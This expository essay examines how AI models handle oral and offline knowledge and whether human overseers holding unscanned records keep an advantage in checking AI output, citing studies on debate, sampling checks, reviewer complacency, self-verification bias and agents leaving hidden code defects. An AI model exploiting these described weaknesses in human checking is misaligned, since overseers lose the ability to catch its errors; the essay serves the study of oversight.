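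Zhang and colleagues conclude that models drift towards outside systems, because the models picked wrong options from those systems more often than the wrong Tibetan option. But two of the three wrong options came from outside systems, so a model choosing among the three at random would pick an outside option twice as often as the Tibetan one. The ratios in the study range from about 1.6 to 2.5, assuming its logarithms are natural, which is close to the ratio of 2 expected from random choice.

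In a second, more convincing test, the researchers took treatment questions that each model had answered correctly and offered three new options, each correct within its own medical system. The prompt made clear that the question was about Tibetan medicine. Four models chose the Tibetan answer 72–85% of the time, Claude about 58% and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 50%. Claude and DeepSeek also had the lowest scores on the original questions, so more of their correct answers there may have been lucky guesses. When the researchers swapped in a Chinese treatment that was wrong even by the standards of Chinese medicine, DeepSeek still chose it 40.5% of the time.

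A language model can invent a tradition by mixing real ones. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, a participant had asked ChatGPT how Māui found the islands and noticed that the answer drew on a different story, in which he catches the sun. Someone who knew neither story would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

A model may make mistakes like this even when it has the right facts. In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from across India marked up 540 stories that models had written about their regions. They found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories, including clichés and unlikely events as well as factual errors. In one story, a family cooks khakhra fresh for breakfast, though it is normally a ready-to-eat snack. When the researchers turned the errors into direct questions, models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8%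 in Indian languages.

### Testing a remedy or a story

These benchmarks measure whether a model describes a tradition faithfully, not whether a Tibetan remedy works. Knowing that a remedy is old, oral or Indigenous isn't enough to tell whether it cures anyone.

Dennison's father had a growth on his tongue that showed signs of being malignant. He avoided surgery, secretly took a herbal preparation from a traditional healer, and after several months the growth disappeared. Dennison doesn't know whether the herbs were responsible, and one case isn't enough to tell, because the growth might have disappeared anyway.

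To find out whether a healer's plant remedy works, researchers would first have to identify the plant and learn from the healer which part to use, how to prepare it and how much to give. Laboratory tests could then check for poisons and for effects on cells, though effects seen in a dish often don't occur in patients. The decisive step is a trial that randomly assigns patients to the remedy or a comparison treatment, with safeguards for anyone who gets worse. If the trial uses the wrong preparation, a negative result is weak evidence about the healer's own remedy.

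Few remedies are scientifically tested. Scientists have screened only about 6% of plant species for medicinal activity, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. The Indian nonprofit SEVA has documented more than 8,600 local practices in farming and animal care. Its founder told Dennison that funders want proof the practices work, but universities have little incentive to test them. Some have suggested that SEVA pay for the tests itself.

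Dennison spoke to a senior figure behind a chatbot that advises more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa, drawing mostly on government and development-agency sources. The chatbot leaves out local practices that may work but have no research behind them, because official advice is easier to defend if a crop fails. That is a reasonable basis for deciding what to recommend, but the chatbot could still mention these practices and say that nobody has tested them, instead of hiding that they exist.

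Historians test oral accounts much as they test written ones. They ask how the speaker came to know the story, who gains from it, and whether independent accounts agree, then look for physical evidence. In 1854 the explorer John Rae passed on Inuit reports that the last survivors of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition had eaten their dead. Charles Dickens attacked the reports in print as unreliable, but in the 1990s researchers described cut marks on the crew's bones that were consistent with them. One confirmed account, oral or written, doesn't show that others are accurate.

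### Recording, consent and control

Recording oral knowledge matters because it can be lost when the people who hold it die. Dharan Ashok, an architect who revives traditional building methods in India, told Dennison that he had missed the chance to learn how to make a type of limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew had died. Cámara-Leret and colleagues found only superficial records for every Amazonian culture whose language is extinct. Recordings also let a community's children learn from them later, even if no language model ever does.

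Recording oral knowledge leaves some of it out. Apprentice healers in north-west Amazonia spend years learning plant names, myths and places together, but a database entry includes only the plant and the ailment it is used for. A model trained on such entries could reproduce them without the warnings or skill that a healer would bring to a patient.

Some knowledge is also not meant for everyone. A community may reserve a ceremony for initiated men, or a song for one family. Mukurtu, archive software first developed with Warumungu people in central Australia, lets a community decide who can open each item. Those rules stop working once someone copies the item into a training set, because a model can't verify whether a user is entitled to the answer. People may also stay silent because their knowledge was once outlawed. Makunga recalls that South Africa once banned traditional medicine, and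 that carrying herbs was treated as witchcraft.

Developers generally collect web text without asking permission. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* that this violates the principle of free, prior and informed consent. They want governments to write into law two Indigenous-led standards under which communities decide what happens to their data. One of these is OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession.

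An elder may agree to an interview without having the authority to speak for the whole community, and members may disagree about who has it. Consent is hard to withdraw after training, because developers can delete a file far more easily than they can remove its influence from a model's weights. If a community refuses consent, models will lack some of its knowledge, and the community may prefer that.

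Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has shown that a community can do the recording itself. In 2018 it asked speakers of Māori to read sentences aloud, and within ten days it had more than 300 hours of labelled speech. It used the recordings to build software that transcribes spoken Māori, including the interviews with elders in its archive. Te Hiku kept the data and wrote a licence that requires outsiders to get permission and to use the data in ways that benefit Māori people. Read sentences are less sensitive than healing knowledge or sacred stories, so other communities may find it harder to decide whether to record what they know.

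### Oral citations on Wikipedia

Wikipedia asks its editors to rely on published sources, which rules out most of what people know only by word of mouth. In 2011 Achal Prabhala, an adviser to the Wikimedia Foundation, led an experiment to get around this. Volunteers in India and South Africa interviewed people about everyday subjects such as children's games, put the recordings online, and cited them in articles in Malayalam, Hindi and Sepedi. Researchers in Namibia later explored a similar approach with a Herero community.

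Other editors objected that readers can't check such a source, but anyone who understands Malayalam can play the recording and confirm what the speaker said. Most readers can't do as much with an out-of-print book. Listeners still can't tell whether the speaker was well informed, or whether people in the next village play the game by the same rules. A published book has usually been through an editor who might have asked about both. Interviewing several people separately and reporting where they disagree would answer some of this objection, though it would take much more work than citing a book.

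An oral citation turns speech into text on a site that developers favour for training. Even if the article attributes a game's rule to one player in Kerala, a model may repeat it as the standard rule. The recordings must also carry a licence that lets anyone reuse them, including for profit. That is harmless for most children's games, but if Te Hiku uploaded its interviews with elders on those terms, it could no longer decide who uses them.

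## Whether offline sources give overseers a lasting advantage

If Te Hiku keeps its interviews with elders private, its staff can use them to check a model's account of what the elders described, but outsiders can't. This gives the staff a verification advantage, which is the ability to detect a model's errors using a source or skill that the model lacks.

An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking a model's work, has this advantage only if they have a source or skill that bears on the claim, the model lacks it, and they have the time and resources to use it. For example, unscanned council minutes give a local historian an advantage in checking a claim about a vote in 1931, but only if she can spare the days it may take to find the right page.

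Much everyday checking gives overseers no lasting advantage over the model, because the model could use the same sources. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources. These checks can catch errors, but a model with a search tool could do them too, just as it could run the catalogue searches that librarians start with.

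Having a source is also different from being able to judge what it says. An archivist may hold the only copy of an old land survey but lack the skill to interpret it, which a surveyor who has never seen the document may have. If the archive puts the survey online, the archivist loses exclusive access, but the surveyor's skill may still help catch a model's misreadings.

Expert judgement is far from perfect. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Rating a lesson leaves more room for opinion than checking a date does, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well people check facts.

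### How many claims to check

Suppose a model writes a long history of a village, and 5% of its checkable claims are false. If a historian picks *n* of them at random and checks each one without making a mistake, her chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one error is 64% with 20 checks and 95% with 60. If the council minutes cover only a tenth of all the claims and she picks from all of them, she can check about one pick in ten. Since 5% of those will be false, each pick has a 0.5% chance of revealing an error, and she has about a 10% chance of finding one in 20 picks. The table also covers the case where she can check every claim but notices only 44% of the errors, as the *EduPanel* experts did.

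| Claims picked | Minutes cover every claim | Minutes cover a tenth | Minutes cover every claim, but she notices 44% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 36% |
| 60 | 95% | 26% | 74% |

She would do better to check only claims the minutes cover, which brings her chance with 20 checks back to 64%. But her result then applies only to those claims. If the model is wrong about 5% of them and 25% of the rest, 23% of all the claims in the history are false, and she couldn't learn that from the minutes.

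The two groups could easily differ. A county history may have quoted the council's main decisions, which would give the model second-hand coverage of the claims she can check. Or the minutes may cover obscure details that the model usually gets wrong, while most of the other claims come from well-known web pages. Her sample would then make the history look less accurate than it is. To estimate the error rate for the other claims, she needs to check a random sample of them against another source, such as old newspapers or interviews.

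Finding one error shows that the history is unreliable but leaves the other errors in place. If the history contains 2,000 checkable claims, about 100 are false, and 60 checks will find three of them on average. At three hours each, those checks would take 180 hours in the reading room. If all 60 claims turned out to be true, the checker could be fairly confident that the error rate for covered claims was below about 5%. After 20 clean checks, she could rule out only rates above about 14%.

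More checks also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) mathematically analyze a review in which a person questions a model about a claim, checks selected details, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Their example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a randomly chosen check has a 1-in-100 chance of exposing the problem, however persuasive the model is.

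Extra checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones by mistake. If the reviewer wrongly marks one check in 50 as failed, a faultless schedule has a 67% chance of passing 20 checks and a 30% chance of passing 60. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with language models as reviewers, so they did not measure how often human reviewers make mistakes.

How much of a system's work people must check also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability with each, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. One possible reason is that some systems indicate more clearly which answers need a second look. A model that abstains when it lacks a fact does this directly, so the historian can reserve her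 time in the archive for those questions.

### An economic argument that checking will fall behind

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI systems will produce work faster than people can check it, and that people will also get worse at checking. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

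cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

The available knowledge includes public knowledge and private data, such as a firm's records. Companies automate a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. They can afford to check the result when checking costs less than a budget that depends on how much an error would cost them. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. An experienced checker can sometimes foresee the outcome without waiting, so experience lowers the cost of checking.

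Catalini and colleagues are most worried about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, while checking still takes human time. Competition pushes companies to use work that nobody has checked. Companies keep the savings but can often leave other people to bear the harm if the work is wrong.

They also describe two ways checkers lose their advantage. One is the "codifier's curse", in which experts who correct a model produce training data for its successor. If a lawyer marks up a model's draft contract, her changes record some of what she knows, and the next model's drafts may not need her corrections. Experts as a group might gain by withholding their corrections, but each has a reason to sell hers, because someone with similar knowledge will probably do so if she refuses.

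The argument about competition applies less well to someone who has the only copy of a document. If the historian refuses to transcribe the minutes for a developer, no rival can sell the same text. Her corrections also reveal only the passages she used, so after correcting three dates she still has an advantage on everything else in the minutes.

The other problem is the "missing junior loop". People learn to check work by doing it, often in junior jobs, and those are the jobs that AI may replace. In the simplest version of the model,

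yearly change in experience = practice at work + simulated practice − *d* × experience

where *d* is the rate at which experience fades. Experience eventually settles at total practice divided by *d*. If all practice comes from work and AI takes over half of it, experience settles at half its former level, and the cost to verify doubles if wages stay the same.

Simulated practice could make up the difference. For example, a trainee archivist might learn on boxes whose contents her teachers already know. But Catalini and colleagues argue that this has a limit, because AI can also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly. They also recommend developing better tools for inspecting what AI systems do, and making companies liable for harm so that the companies have a reason to spend more on checking.

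### Which parts have evidence

The paper presents a theory, and much of its conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the simplest version, enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate. That assumption may be reasonable for writing software, but it doesn't hold for arbitrary facts. No amount of computing will reveal who voted against the village well if the only record is in a box. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest tasks need specific private data, yet in their formula more computing power can always make up for missing knowledge.

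The theory models the codifier's curse less fully than the loss of junior work. Its longer version includes an equation for the curse, but the core model omits it to keep the mathematics manageable. Neither version estimates how much of an expert's knowledge a developer can capture from her corrections. The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues suggests that a model can infer some of this knowledge, although mostly about how tutors spoke to pupils.

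In one of the paper's extensions, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so a more experienced checker costs more per task even though she works faster. Taken literally, this would mean that losing experience makes checking cheaper, the opposite of what the missing junior loop predicts. Which effect is larger depends on wages that the paper does not measure.

A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people used AI to replace work, and held steady or grew where they used it to assist workers. This is evidence that some junior jobs are disappearing, but it does not show that anyone has become worse at checking AI, an effect that would take years to appear.

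Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to check AI, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Their model includes a large penalty for this, but they assume its size. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports some measurements from questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers without being told which model had written them, and all six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

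That result is a good reason not to let a model check itself. It is weaker evidence against having a different model do the checking, and Humphries caught most of Gemini's transcription errors by comparing its text with the output of two other models. But if the only relevant document is in a locked cabinet, all the models lack it, and their agreement does little to show that they are right.

### Handing the model the file

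Overseers often lose the advantage of an offline source by sharing it with the model. A manager uploads a customer's correspondence to get a useful answer about that customer, and a researcher lets an agent use her library login. This makes sense, because most people care more about getting a correct answer than about keeping an advantage over the model. Once the model can read the source too, the overseer's remaining advantage is her skill in judging whether the model has read it correctly.

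The effect on other people's models depends on what happens to the file afterwards. If the developer doesn't keep or train on it, the file improves only that conversation. But private text can escape in ways that neither the user nor the developer intended. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites a report that data brokers sold searchable chatbot conversations they had collected through browser extensions. Some included patient information that healthcare workers had typed in.

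An overseer could keep a way to test the model by withholding some records from it. A hospital might connect its model to most of its incident reports but withhold a random tenth. Staff could then ask about incidents in the withheld reports and see whether the model admits that it has no record of them or invents an account. Because they chose the reports at random, the result would be a fair guide to how the model behaves when other reports are missing. But the model would be less useful without these reports, and a hospital should not withhold any that staff need for patients' safety.

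Making a document public ends exclusive access in the same way, but it can also make checking easier. Once an archive has put the minutes online in searchable form, the historian no longer has an advantage over a model with a search tool, but she and anyone else can check a claim in a minute instead of a day. Archives are digitising slowly, so most paper records won't be online soon, though any particular box could be.

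### What models are likely to go on lacking

New events keep creating facts that no model has. Somebody who attended last night's council meeting knows how the vote went before anyone publishes it. That advantage may last only until the local paper reports the vote, but there will be another meeting next month. Collins and Thorne make a similar point about scientists, who keep producing unwritten knowledge as they work. A checker therefore has a lasting advantage only if she keeps attending meetings.

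Physical inspection also provides new information, as when the volunteers at Los Alamos could see that their equipment had no red button. But machines can inspect things too. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which its human supervisor can't see from the floor.

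In the example, the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot's next move is dangerous. She values a safe move at +430 and a dangerous one at −840, so letting the robot go ahead is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 on average, and she allows it. She would stop it if she knew it asked for help only after finding a hazard. Tong's numbers are invented, but the example shows how a person can lose the advantage of being there when a machine has better sensors.

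Some records will stay out of models because their owners want them to. Te Hiku's interviews may remain private for as long as the community wishes, and a court may keep a file sealed for decades. This exclusive access can last longer than any other kind, but it is hard to use for the public's benefit, because an owner who can tell that a model's claim is false may be unable to prove it without disclosing the record.

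Chiesa and colleagues studied whether mathematics offers a way to confirm a claim about a secret without learning the secret. Suppose a company says it has designed a drug molecule that passes a set of laboratory tests. A possible partner wants confirmation, but the company won't hand over a sample because the partner could use it to work out the molecule's structure, which is a trade secret. The researchers proved that no general method lets the partner confirm every such claim while keeping the structure hidden, even if the check can take far longer than the original tests.

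If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the company can prove that it has valid signed results for some molecule without revealing which one. The same method could let an employer confirm that a physician judged someone fit for work without seeing the medical records. In both cases, whoever relies on the proof has to trust the signer to report honestly and keep the signing key secret.

People also keep the right to decide some questions. The furniture firm's hospital customer could take 90 days to pay because the sales director had the authority to agree to it. A model might have predicted that decision from years of emails, but a correct prediction would not have bound the firm. Likewise, a patient decides how much pain she will accept for a better chance of recovery. Zhang and colleagues note that some research on checking AI treats human judgements as correct by definition, whereas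 in their own work the person can be wrong.

This authority covers only what the person has the right to decide. The director can decide the payment term but not whether the customer paid last Tuesday. People also delegate decisions to software, and someone who approves every recommendation without reading it still has the authority but no longer uses it to check anything.

A single scan or upload can therefore end an advantage based on one existing document. People who keep gathering new information, or who have the right to settle a question, are likely to keep their advantage longer.

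### Experiments in which one side could not read the text

Researchers have tested what happens when only one side has the source, but they gave it to the AI system, or to people standing in for it, rather than to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judge couldn't read the story. In one condition, two people who had read it argued for opposite answers. In the other, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The debaters and the adviser could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

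Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. Single advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. In 52% of the cases where judges went wrong with a single adviser, they failed to get the key evidence from an adviser who was hiding it. In debates, an opponent could point that evidence out. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges could do well without seeing most of the text.

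The advisers' skill mattered. When GPT-4 did the arguing, Michael and colleagues found no clear difference between debate and a single adviser. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories with models that argued more effectively. The table gives the percentage of questions judges answered correctly.

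| What the judge had | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A model that could read the whole story got 92.5% of the questions right. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

Later work suggests that these benefits depended partly on the hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments in which debaters had no private source, and report that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. In their own study, Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments without a private text. They collected decisions from 507 people across several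 experiments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while a single adviser did not improve it. Results for models acting as judges were mixed.

An overseer with an offline file is in the opposite position from these judges, so the experiments do not measure how many errors she would catch. But the model judge's results suggest that having the text helps. It scored 92.5% with the story, about 17 percentage points more than after a debate and 44 more than with only the question. However, each story was short enough to read in one sitting, whereas someone with 50 boxes of correspondence first has to find the relevant letter.

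The experiments apply more directly to everyone who has to rely on that overseer. If a company's archivist tells the public that a confidential file contradicts a chatbot, the public is in the position of a judge listening to a single adviser. The public cannot tell whether she has left out a page that weakens her claim. A second reader with full access and a reason to disagree could point out the omission, as opponents did in the debates.

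### Keeping people alert

An overseer who has the right file and the skill to read it can still fail to look at it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a hidden defect in the code. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

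People also use shortcuts to decide what needs checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users treated fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. This is especially dangerous with offline sources, because a reference to an archival box looks like evidence even if nobody has opened it.

Better AI may make people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, now at Harvard Business School's AI institute, asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications for mathematical ability. According to a summary quoted by the blogger Jason Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The HBS AI Institute quotes Dell'Acqua as calling this risk "falling asleep at the wheel".

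Carelessness can also be a reasonable response to how employers pay people. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a theory by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which employers must pay more to keep people vigilant as AI errors become rarer. Suppose checking an answer takes $2 worth of effort, and the employer can see only whether the final answer was right. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of being right by at most five percentage points. The bonus for a right answer therefore has to be at least $40 to make checking worthwhile.

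If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the bonus has to be $2,000, and the employer pays it mostly for answers that would have been right anyway. At that price, the employer may prefer to accept the occasional error. The problem comes from incentives, so it could arise even if the reviewer never got bored or tired.

An employer could reduce the cost by paying for errors caught instead of right answers, though somebody would have to confirm that each one was an error. Planting known errors among the answers would also help, because the employer could measure how many the reviewer found, and the reviewer would have a reason to keep looking. Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to concentrate. For example, a model without access to an archive might decline questions about unscanned records but answer questions about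 published history.

Offline sources make it harder for reviewers to stay vigilant because each check takes longer. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 online checks may still make another, since it takes only a minute, but few would make another trip to a record office after 50 trips that turned up no errors.

### When the offline source is wrong

A paper record can contain errors too. The clerk who wrote the council minutes may have misheard a name or left out an argument that embarrassed the chairman. If the model learned the correct name from a newspaper, a historian who trusts the minutes will mark a true statement as false.

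Mistakes in the minutes matter more as models improve. Suppose the minutes cover 1,000 of a model's claims, 5% of the claims are false, and the minutes are wrong about 2% of the facts. The historian will find about 69 disagreements, and the model will be right in 19 of them. If only 1% of the model's claims are false, she will find about 30 disagreements, and the model will be right in about 20. At that point, she should look for a third source when the two disagree.

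Even carefully prepared answer keys can contain errors. When Michael and colleagues examined the debates in which judges' answers had been marked wrong, they found that 13% involved a question with a false premise or an official answer that was plainly wrong. Some of those judges may have been right.

Offline documents can also be forgeries. Experts can examine the paper and handwriting, trace who has owned the document, and compare it with independent records from the time. A digital signature can show who issued a modern record and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest official can sign a false statement. If only one copy of a document exists and its owner won't let outsiders examine it, a forgery may go undetected for years.
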